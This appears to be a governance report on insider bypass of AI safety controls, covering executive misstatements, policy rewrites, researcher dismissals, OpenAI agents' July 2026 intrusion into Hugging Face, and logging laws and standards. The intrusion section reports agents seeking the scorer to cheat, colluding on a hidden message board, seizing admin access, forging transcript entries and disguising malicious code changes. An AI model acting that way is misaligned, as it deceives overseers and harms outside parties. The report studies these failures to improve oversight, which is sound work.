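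According to a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that its safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said another model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

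The India test is the best established of these incidents because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. The accounts about Altman come largely from people who had lost confidence in him, and he may have misunderstood what others told him. OpenAI's directors dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within five days. A law firm that investigated for the company concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. Even so, Toner's request to see the approvals shows how a director can test an executive's claim that a safety review took place.

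### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

Leaders don't need to evade a rule they have the authority to rewrite. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

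On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a comprehensive rewrite that separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. Another is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other circumstances, the company may consider a pause.

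Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. One objection is that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put a company behind its competitors, and the new version no longer requires a pause in that case.

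An audit log would not help settle this disagreement. The policy's owner changed it openly, gave a reason, and published the old and new texts. The log entry for the threshold change would have every field filled in, including the approver, so a system designed to detect unapproved changes would correctly raise no alert.

Anthropic keeps earlier versions on a public page, which makes the change easy to criticise. For several smaller revisions, it also provides a copy with the changes marked. The page lists no marked copy for the February rewrite, perhaps because so much had changed that it would have been unreadable. Readers who want to know which promises disappeared have to compare the two texts or rely on someone's summary. For a major rewrite, a company could publish a list of every commitment it has removed or weakened, with the reason for each.

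### Boards, auditors and embedded evaluators

If executives can change the rules and order others to approve exceptions, the remaining checks have to come from people they don't control. The board is the most obvious choice because it can dismiss the chief executive. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a series of concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers the most important one to be that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Directors can apply that duty only to issues they know about. In the India case, according to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

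Internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to the board, could give it more reliable information. Gomez and colleagues divide their possible work into audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Access controls and logging fall under system audits, and release approvals and override controls fall under governance audits. Governance audits cost the least and interfere least with releases, and their findings stay valid longest because governance arrangements change slowly.

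Annual audits may be too infrequent to catch unapproved releases promptly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year could find that three releases had gone ahead without proper approval since the last visit. Continuous checks of the approval records would detect such releases sooner, but would require permanent access to sensitive systems. Auditors could read the most sensitive material in a secure room or for a limited time, which reduces the risk of leaks but also makes it easier to restrict what they see. An internal auditor at a company led by its founder may also find it difficult to be independent.

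In a pilot, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model, including the text redacted from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). This let METR judge whether the redactions hid anything important. The report covered the risk of harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise describes outside assessments of models and their safeguards. Neither kind of review would necessarily detect that an administrator had recently exempted an account from safety rules.

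Anthropic's current policy requires outside review only if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has that ability. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The company also promises to have a third party review about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. That review could reveal a missing approval, but it doesn't cover whether an approved decision was good.

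Embedded evaluators would go further. They are outsiders who work inside the company with more access to its models and internal information than external testers usually get. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having them. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this, including who should pay the evaluators, what access they should have and how to protect their independence.

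To detect insider bypass, evaluators would benefit most from access to the live safety settings, the list of exemptions and the separately stored logs. They should be able to read these without asking an employee for each extract, because an executive can pressure the employee. The company also shouldn't be able to remove an evaluator without telling someone outside, such as a regulator. Otherwise it could quietly remove an evaluator who found something embarrassing.

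Employees may notice a bypass before any of these people do. Anthropic promises to let staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, to investigate promptly and to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy doesn't guarantee this for reports about the chief executive. The company also promises that non-disparagement agreements won't prevent anyone from raising safety concerns.

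Staff can only report problems they know about. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The policy now requires the company to share them with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change follows the principle of least privilege, but it also means fewer people could recognise a false statement in a report.

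### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

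The three dismissed researchers published a letter on 8 October. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do things that used to be a normal part of their work, and they urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

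KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that Balesni had a similar conversation. OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and OpenAI board members and executives had supported his work with outsiders.

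OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement of 9 October, printed by Financial Express, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not more specific about its reasons.

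The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even if they work on safety, and employment disputes often involve facts it can't publish. But privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the researchers themselves. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three of them directly if it had specific concerns. The researchers also have an obvious interest in presenting their dismissals as retaliation, and none of them responded to NPR's interview requests.

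Wang's case is the easiest to check against records. She said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove her access. IT didn't act, she couldn't remove the access herself, and her phone showed the executive's messages together with her own. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

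If that is accurate, OpenAI failed to apply least privilege and then punished the person who pointed it out. If she opened many of the executive's emails, or reported the access only after someone noticed it, the company's decision looks much more reasonable. The mail system's log should show which messages someone opened from her account and when, though some entries may come from a phone downloading messages that nobody read. The IT department's records should contain both of her requests. OpenAI could give these records to Wang and an independent reviewer without publishing the executive's email.

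The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if all three were justified. Evaluators need employees to explain log entries and to tell them which records exist. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may tell its new outside assessors, and by showing the assessors those rules.

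## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: when the privileged actor is an AI system

A second approver, a staff hotline and the threat of dismissal are all designed for human insiders. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI had received alerts about its agents weeks earlier and had transcripts of most of what they did, but it did not connect the agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

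### Why an agent counts as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the US government's definition of insider risk to two elements: authorised access to information, systems or people, and actions that can do damage. An AI agent has such access if it reads internal files and runs commands through an account the company gave it. As evidence of damaging actions, the paper cites experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions or tried to switch off their oversight. It acknowledges that models that behave this way in adversarial tests may not do so in ordinary use.

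The official definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an investigator doesn't have to decide whether a model can have intentions. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or to personnel. A security team that applied them literally could monitor an analyst closely and ignore an agent working on the same files.

The memo is about US government agencies, which now run AI models on classified networks, but its argument applies equally to an AI developer's own agents. The memo recommends testing whether a model misuses its access in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and having controls that still work if the model evades both the testing and the monitoring.

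### Copies, speed, shared logins and no deterrent

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The Hugging Face incident suggests otherwise.

A second approver helps because colleagues differ from each other, but copies of a model differ much less. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found in OpenAI's records. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also offers to the public. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it.

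One agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after a fellow agent objected. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. If each step of the attack had required a second agent's approval, the second agent would usually have given it.

The agents also worked faster than most review schedules allow for. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. By comparison, Nickolas Sharp copied Ubiquiti's code repositories eleven days after he misused his AWS access.

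OpenAI had deliberately given many agents the same login to an internal store of software packages, although companies usually forbid staff to share passwords. In May, agents used that login to leave each other messages, so the login alone couldn't show which agent had written each one. OpenAI withdrew the login from new work in early July. The agents then signed their messages with names they had made up, such as PHASEONE10841, and investigators had to search the transcripts to identify each author.

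Sharp's six-year prison term may deter other administrators, but a court cannot punish an AI agent. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model, though the prospect of a shutdown is probably a weak deterrent for agents. Several agreed to run experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents.

Agents are easier to catch than people in one respect, because they write out their reasoning before they act. In July, much of that reasoning was frank. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A company that reads such text in time can stop an agent while it is still planning.

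### A test that became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in software. The company had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, under an approved exemption with an ordinary purpose.

Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have not been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

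Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for information about the program that would score them. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected this program to read their transcripts and reject a dishonest solution. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed with an answer they had already worked out. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions in its account. Both explanations may be right, because among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, the investigators' software labelled 97 as seeking information about the scoring program and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records.

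Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Lack of intent wouldn't exclude the agents from the US definition of insider risk, which covers unwitting harm. A better reason to doubt that they were insiders is that their authorised access covered only the test machines and the package store. They got into Hugging Face through an ordinary break-in, using credentials they had found online, so only the beginning of the incident is an insider case.

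### Alerts from May to July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report as showing that it missed, and failed to act on, several warnings. OpenAI describes these:

| Date in 2026 | What people or systems at OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No response described |
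| 27 June | A tool flagged suspicious network activity; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found unauthorised administrator access to the package store | Took the store offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the test and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |

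OpenAI kept the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, but the system that now checks such reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI had focused that kind of monitoring on coding agents used inside the company. It claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what to look for.

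People read the alerts, but the main failure was that they didn't understand what they had found or didn't pass it on. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it or of why it mattered.

OpenAI then treated the administrator access as a software flaw, which it repaired and reported to the software's maker. Those steps were sensible for a flaw, but most companies would also have suspended an employee who had secretly become an administrator. OpenAI started new agents two days later, and most of those that went on to attack Hugging Face ran on a model that had taken part in the June compromise.

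Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed safety researchers, says he had also warned about monitoring, though OpenAI denies dismissing him for the warning. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Neither company could have confirmed the connection so quickly from its own logs alone.

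Detection took longer in the Medicare portal case. OpenAI's agents accessed the portal, which belongs to the US government's health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. These dates don't show whether the relevant logs were missing, unread or misunderstood. Better logging would not necessarily have shortened the delay in telling the government, which lasted between ten days and nearly six weeks, because OpenAI already knew about the access. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection.

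### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the start as 7 July, and almost all the records the researchers saw date from then or later. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so METR and Redwood didn't check OpenAI's account of the earlier alerts.

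OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. They write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that their worry that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redaction.

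OpenAI also chose the first transcripts it provided, about 285 in two batches, by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board, of which 15 concerned Hugging Face. They could find the author of only three of the 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

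OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that created them and found the likely source of six more. They were using one record to measure the gaps in another, as Zhao proposes. Without the messages, they would have found it much harder to show that the first selection left out most of the attack.

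Some evidence was still missing:

- Most individual actions had no recorded time. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock, and tested the method on 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times.
- Some transcripts stopped early or lost activity when an agent's machine reset. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board.
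- They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package store.
- They couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly, but they couldn't rule it out. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

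### False entries in the transcripts

Many agents looked for ways to change their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so. Some edited or deleted log files on their own machines, but this did not affect the real transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The investigators found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry in a real transcript.

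Agents did put false entries into new parts of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded command or output differs from what happened. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" has the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents had gained control of a component that ran their commands and reported the results, and the transcript recorded whatever that component reported. As with Horizon, a sealed store would have preserved the false entries.

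The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' examples, unless OpenAI means only that no grader or monitor relied on the altered entries. Even then, the claim is not very reassuring, because a later investigator had to rely on the altered transcripts.

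### What an agent's log needs

The system that starts an agent should give it its own identity. The log should link that identity to the model version, the task, the person who launched the run and any agent that delegated the work. Software can issue tens of thousands of separate credentials, and each can expire when its run ends. The log can also include the name an agent chooses for itself, but that shouldn't be the agent's only identifier.

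The log also has to go immediately to storage that the agent can't write to. Agents deleted files from their own machines, which would have been a serious loss if OpenAI had kept no other record. Agents shouldn't be able to read the log store either, since in July they worked hard to learn how the system would check them.

The system around an agent should record the agent's actions, because the agent's own description of them may be false. One agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the agent like an untrusted user of a computer. The program that runs the agent then acts like the core of an operating system. Every action has to pass through that program, which makes it a natural place to keep the record.

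This works only if the agent can't take over the program that runs it. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent systems and found that all four enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text. OpenAI's false entries show why a record also needs a source further from the agent, such as the network gateway or the service that receives a request.

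An alert then has to reach someone who will stop the agent. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. False alarms will interrupt some legitimate research, and staff may eventually dismiss alerts too easily, so someone outside the research team should review the dismissals.

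### The limits of reading long transcripts

No team could have read over a thousand transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Using the agents cost an estimated $400,000.

The reading agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When one summarised the disguised change to Hugging Face's code, it didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second then suggested that the first had made the change sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the change. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have detected one. A model from another developer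 would have been more independent, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to show a competitor its models' raw reasoning.

More human readers might not have solved the problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research records from honest ones, scoring about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

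Simple automatic checks can catch some bypasses without anyone interpreting a transcript. OpenAI's agents created two unauthorised administrator accounts on the package store on the evening of 26 June. A program that compared the store's administrators with an approved list every minute would have flagged the accounts that evening. Responders identified the administrator-level compromise nine days later, after the store had stopped working.

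## What laws and standards require of logs and of those who control them

OpenAI chose which of its agents' actions to record, who would receive the alerts, and which transcripts outside investigators saw first. A law could take some of these choices away from companies. So far, laws written for AI barely regulate who may alter a log, while an older American rule for stockbrokers is much stricter.

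### What the EU AI Act requires a system to record

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only from high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, identify people at a distance, or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so the logging rules would probably not have covered the changes to Grok's prompt.

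According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help people monitor the system or identify a risk or a "substantial modification". The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines such a modification as a change that the provider didn't plan when it first assessed the system, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Raising a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 overnight could qualify, but Article 12 doesn't mention changes to settings.

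The article lists the minimum log contents for systems that identify people at a distance: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require the log to name people who changed the system.

Two other articles set the retention period. Article 19 covers providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 covers deployers, which use it (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. An administrator who cut retention to one day, as Nickolas Sharp did at Ubiquiti, would put the company in breach. But neither article requires a lock to prevent such a change or an alert to expose it.

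None of these three articles requires logs to be tamper-evident. A regulator could argue that an editable log can't provide the "traceability" that Article 12 requires, and a technical standard may eventually adopt that reading. Until then, a company can reply that Article 12 doesn't mention altering logs.

The EU AI Act's cybersecurity rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter how a system behaves. An administrator with a valid login isn't a third party and usually doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability. The same article requires security measures to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a regulator might reasonably count insiders among those risks. But a company that ignored insiders could cite the more specific wording about third parties in its defence.

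All four articles were due to apply to the first group of high-risk systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess systems weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before its deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

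### Inspectors with five years, logs with six months

A competent authority can obtain the logs by sending the provider a reasoned request, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*. The July regulation gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data from any medium, question staff and seal records. The Office can also order a company to keep all the data needed for an assessment, and impose daily penalties on a company that resists an inspection.

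These powers would make it harder for executives to control what an investigator sees, as OpenAI could when METR and Redwood visited. But the Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, while a company may be free to delete its logs after six months. Suppose an administrator at a credit-scoring company disables a safeguard for one night in January 2029, and an employee complains to the AI Office in October. The company could have lawfully deleted that night's log in July, before the Office knew of the case and could order the company to keep it.

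The Act requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A prudent company would keep records of changes to safety rules for at least the five years in which it can be fined.

### When a filter becomes a legal duty

From 2 December 2026, a year before the logging rules apply, the July regulation will ban AI systems made to produce sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the regulation include refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, classifiers and usage restrictions.

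These are almost the same places where an insider can weaken a safety rule. An employee who secretly switched off the relevant filter could therefore leave the company selling a prohibited system. The listed safeguards don't include a record of who changes them, so a company that wants to show it kept its filters running will have to arrange for one itself.

Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code, signatories should state which attackers, including insiders, the security of their most capable models must withstand. Measures against insider threats include background checks on people who could read or change unreleased model weights, training in recognising such threats, and isolation of the models themselves. Insider threats under the code include theft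 or sabotage by a model, which looks sensible after the attack on Hugging Face.

The code concentrates on the weights, however. Someone who raises a classifier's threshold leaves the weights as they were.

### The stockbrokers' rule

SEC Rule 17a-4(f) sets out how broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves, must keep electronic records. They must keep most of these records for three or six years. From 1997, the rule allowed only write-once storage.

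In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which lets a firm keep an audit trail from which it can re-create the original of any record later changed or deleted. The amendment took effect on 3 January 2023, according to Ascensus' *SEC Final Rule on Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*. Mondaq's *SEC adopts amendments to electronic recordkeeping requirements* explains that the trail must include the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and the identity of the person who took it.

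For the overnight threshold change, a trail like this would fill four of the six fields in a useful log entry. A separate rule would still have to require the other two, the approver and the reason.

The SEC changed the rule because the old one no longer matched how firms work. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) notes that many brokers constantly update their systems, which write-once storage doesn't allow. Brokers therefore tended to keep a second copy of their records only for regulators, and Davis Polk (2022) report that brokers had long seen little benefit in this copy. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the chair compared the old method to burning a CD.

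The new option, an audit trail, is cheaper than write-once storage but offers weaker protection against a privileged actor. It allows edits that write-once storage would prevent and relies on software to record them, so an administrator who controls that software may be able to make an unrecorded change. The rule requires firms to keep the trail secure and authentic, but it doesn't require an outside party to hold a hash of it.

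Regulators must also be able to get the records without the firm's cooperation. Under the old rule, a firm had to hire a third party that could download the records and had promised to give regulators access. Since the amendment, one of the firm's own executives can make that promise instead, as Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules* describes. This saves money and keeps confidential records away from a contractor. But at a firm run like FTX, the executive could easily be someone who had helped grant the exemption.

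Cloud companies that store brokers' records must make their own commitment, which can be a promise not to obstruct regulators. This option suits a company that holds encrypted files and can't produce readable copies.

### Technical standards

NIST's catalogue of security controls is more specific about insiders than any of the AI laws. US federal agencies must use it, and some contractors must under their contracts, but it is optional for most AI companies.

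Control AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53 requires an organisation to identify duties that should be split between different people and set up access accordingly. Under NIST's guidance, for example, staff who administer access controls shouldn't also administer the audit function. AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated people when it detects any of these.

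How much protection an agency has to provide depends on how serious a failure of the system would be:

| NIST's baseline | Protection of logs and separation of duties |
|---|---|
| Low | Basic protection and alerts under AU-9 |
| Moderate | Also separation of duties, and only a chosen subset of privileged users may manage logging |
| High | Also storage on a separate system, and cryptographic protection of the records |
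| None; an organisation may add them | Write-once media, and approval by two people before anyone moves or deletes a log |

An agency could therefore run an AI system at the moderate level without hashing its logs, and at the high level without write-once storage. AU-9 also leaves a gap by covering only "unauthorised" actions. If an agency's rules allow an administrator to delete old logs, the deletion is authorised even when its purpose is to hide a bypass. Requiring a second person's approval would make this harder, but none of NIST's three baselines requires it.

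Published AI standards require less. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, requires organisations to decide at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. Its logging control doesn't specify that the logs be protected from the people who run the system. A more detailed international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. It could settle whether Article 12 implies tamper-evidence, if the EU adopts a version that addresses this.

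### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on the most capable AI models, and their main duties fall on the largest developers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

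| State | Internal use of models | Incident reports | Whistleblowers | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer's published safety framework must cover it; regular summaries go to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Protection from retaliation; anonymous internal reports | None |
| New York | A framework modelled on California's | Within 72 hours | None in this law | None |
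| Illinois | The published framework must cover it | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymous internal reports; a state hotline | Every year from 2028 |

California's law is unusual in explicitly mentioning insiders. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". As in the European code, the protection concerns the weights. The law also bans materially false statements about whether a developer follows its own framework, which prosecutors could use against a company that denies a bypass. They would need evidence, but the law doesn't require an audit log of changes to safety rules.

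Few insider bypasses would count as reportable incidents. California's definition includes tampering with model weights only if it leads to death or injury. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an administrator disabled a filter for a night, this would not normally be reportable unless serious harm followed.

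Developers in Illinois face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the software reseller Carahsoft. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

### Whether Illinois auditors will see the logs

The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Auditors must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer.

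The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Law firms' summaries of the Act don't list logs among these materials. An auditor who has to test internal controls could make a strong case for seeing the access logs, since a written procedure doesn't show whether staff follow it. The company could answer that a sample is enough, or that it never kept the log requested. The auditor would also have to follow the company's security rules, which might mean reading the records on the company's machines.

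A more serious limit is that the audit measures a company only against its own framework. Akerman, another law firm, compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose facts without judging whether the companies are good investments. If a company's framework doesn't promise that two people will approve a change to a classifier, and Anthropic's doesn't, the auditor may have no reason to check for a second approval.

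Even so, Illinois goes further than California and New York, which have no clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of each audit. They must also keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026). An investigator in 2033 could therefore read an auditor's findings from 2028 even if the underlying logs no longer existed.

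### Protection for staff who report a bypass

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. If the company retaliates, they can sue, and a court can order it to stop and pay their legal fees.

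Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. California's SB 53 already contains most of what the similar Illinois channel requires, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois version as an advance.

Many people who might notice a bypass fall outside the protected group. An engineer who maintains billing software might find a strange exemption in the customer database, but that engineer doesn't manage catastrophic risk. Contractors may not qualify as employees. An exemption for one account may also be too small to count as a catastrophic risk, although a protected employee could still report it if it contradicted the company's published framework.

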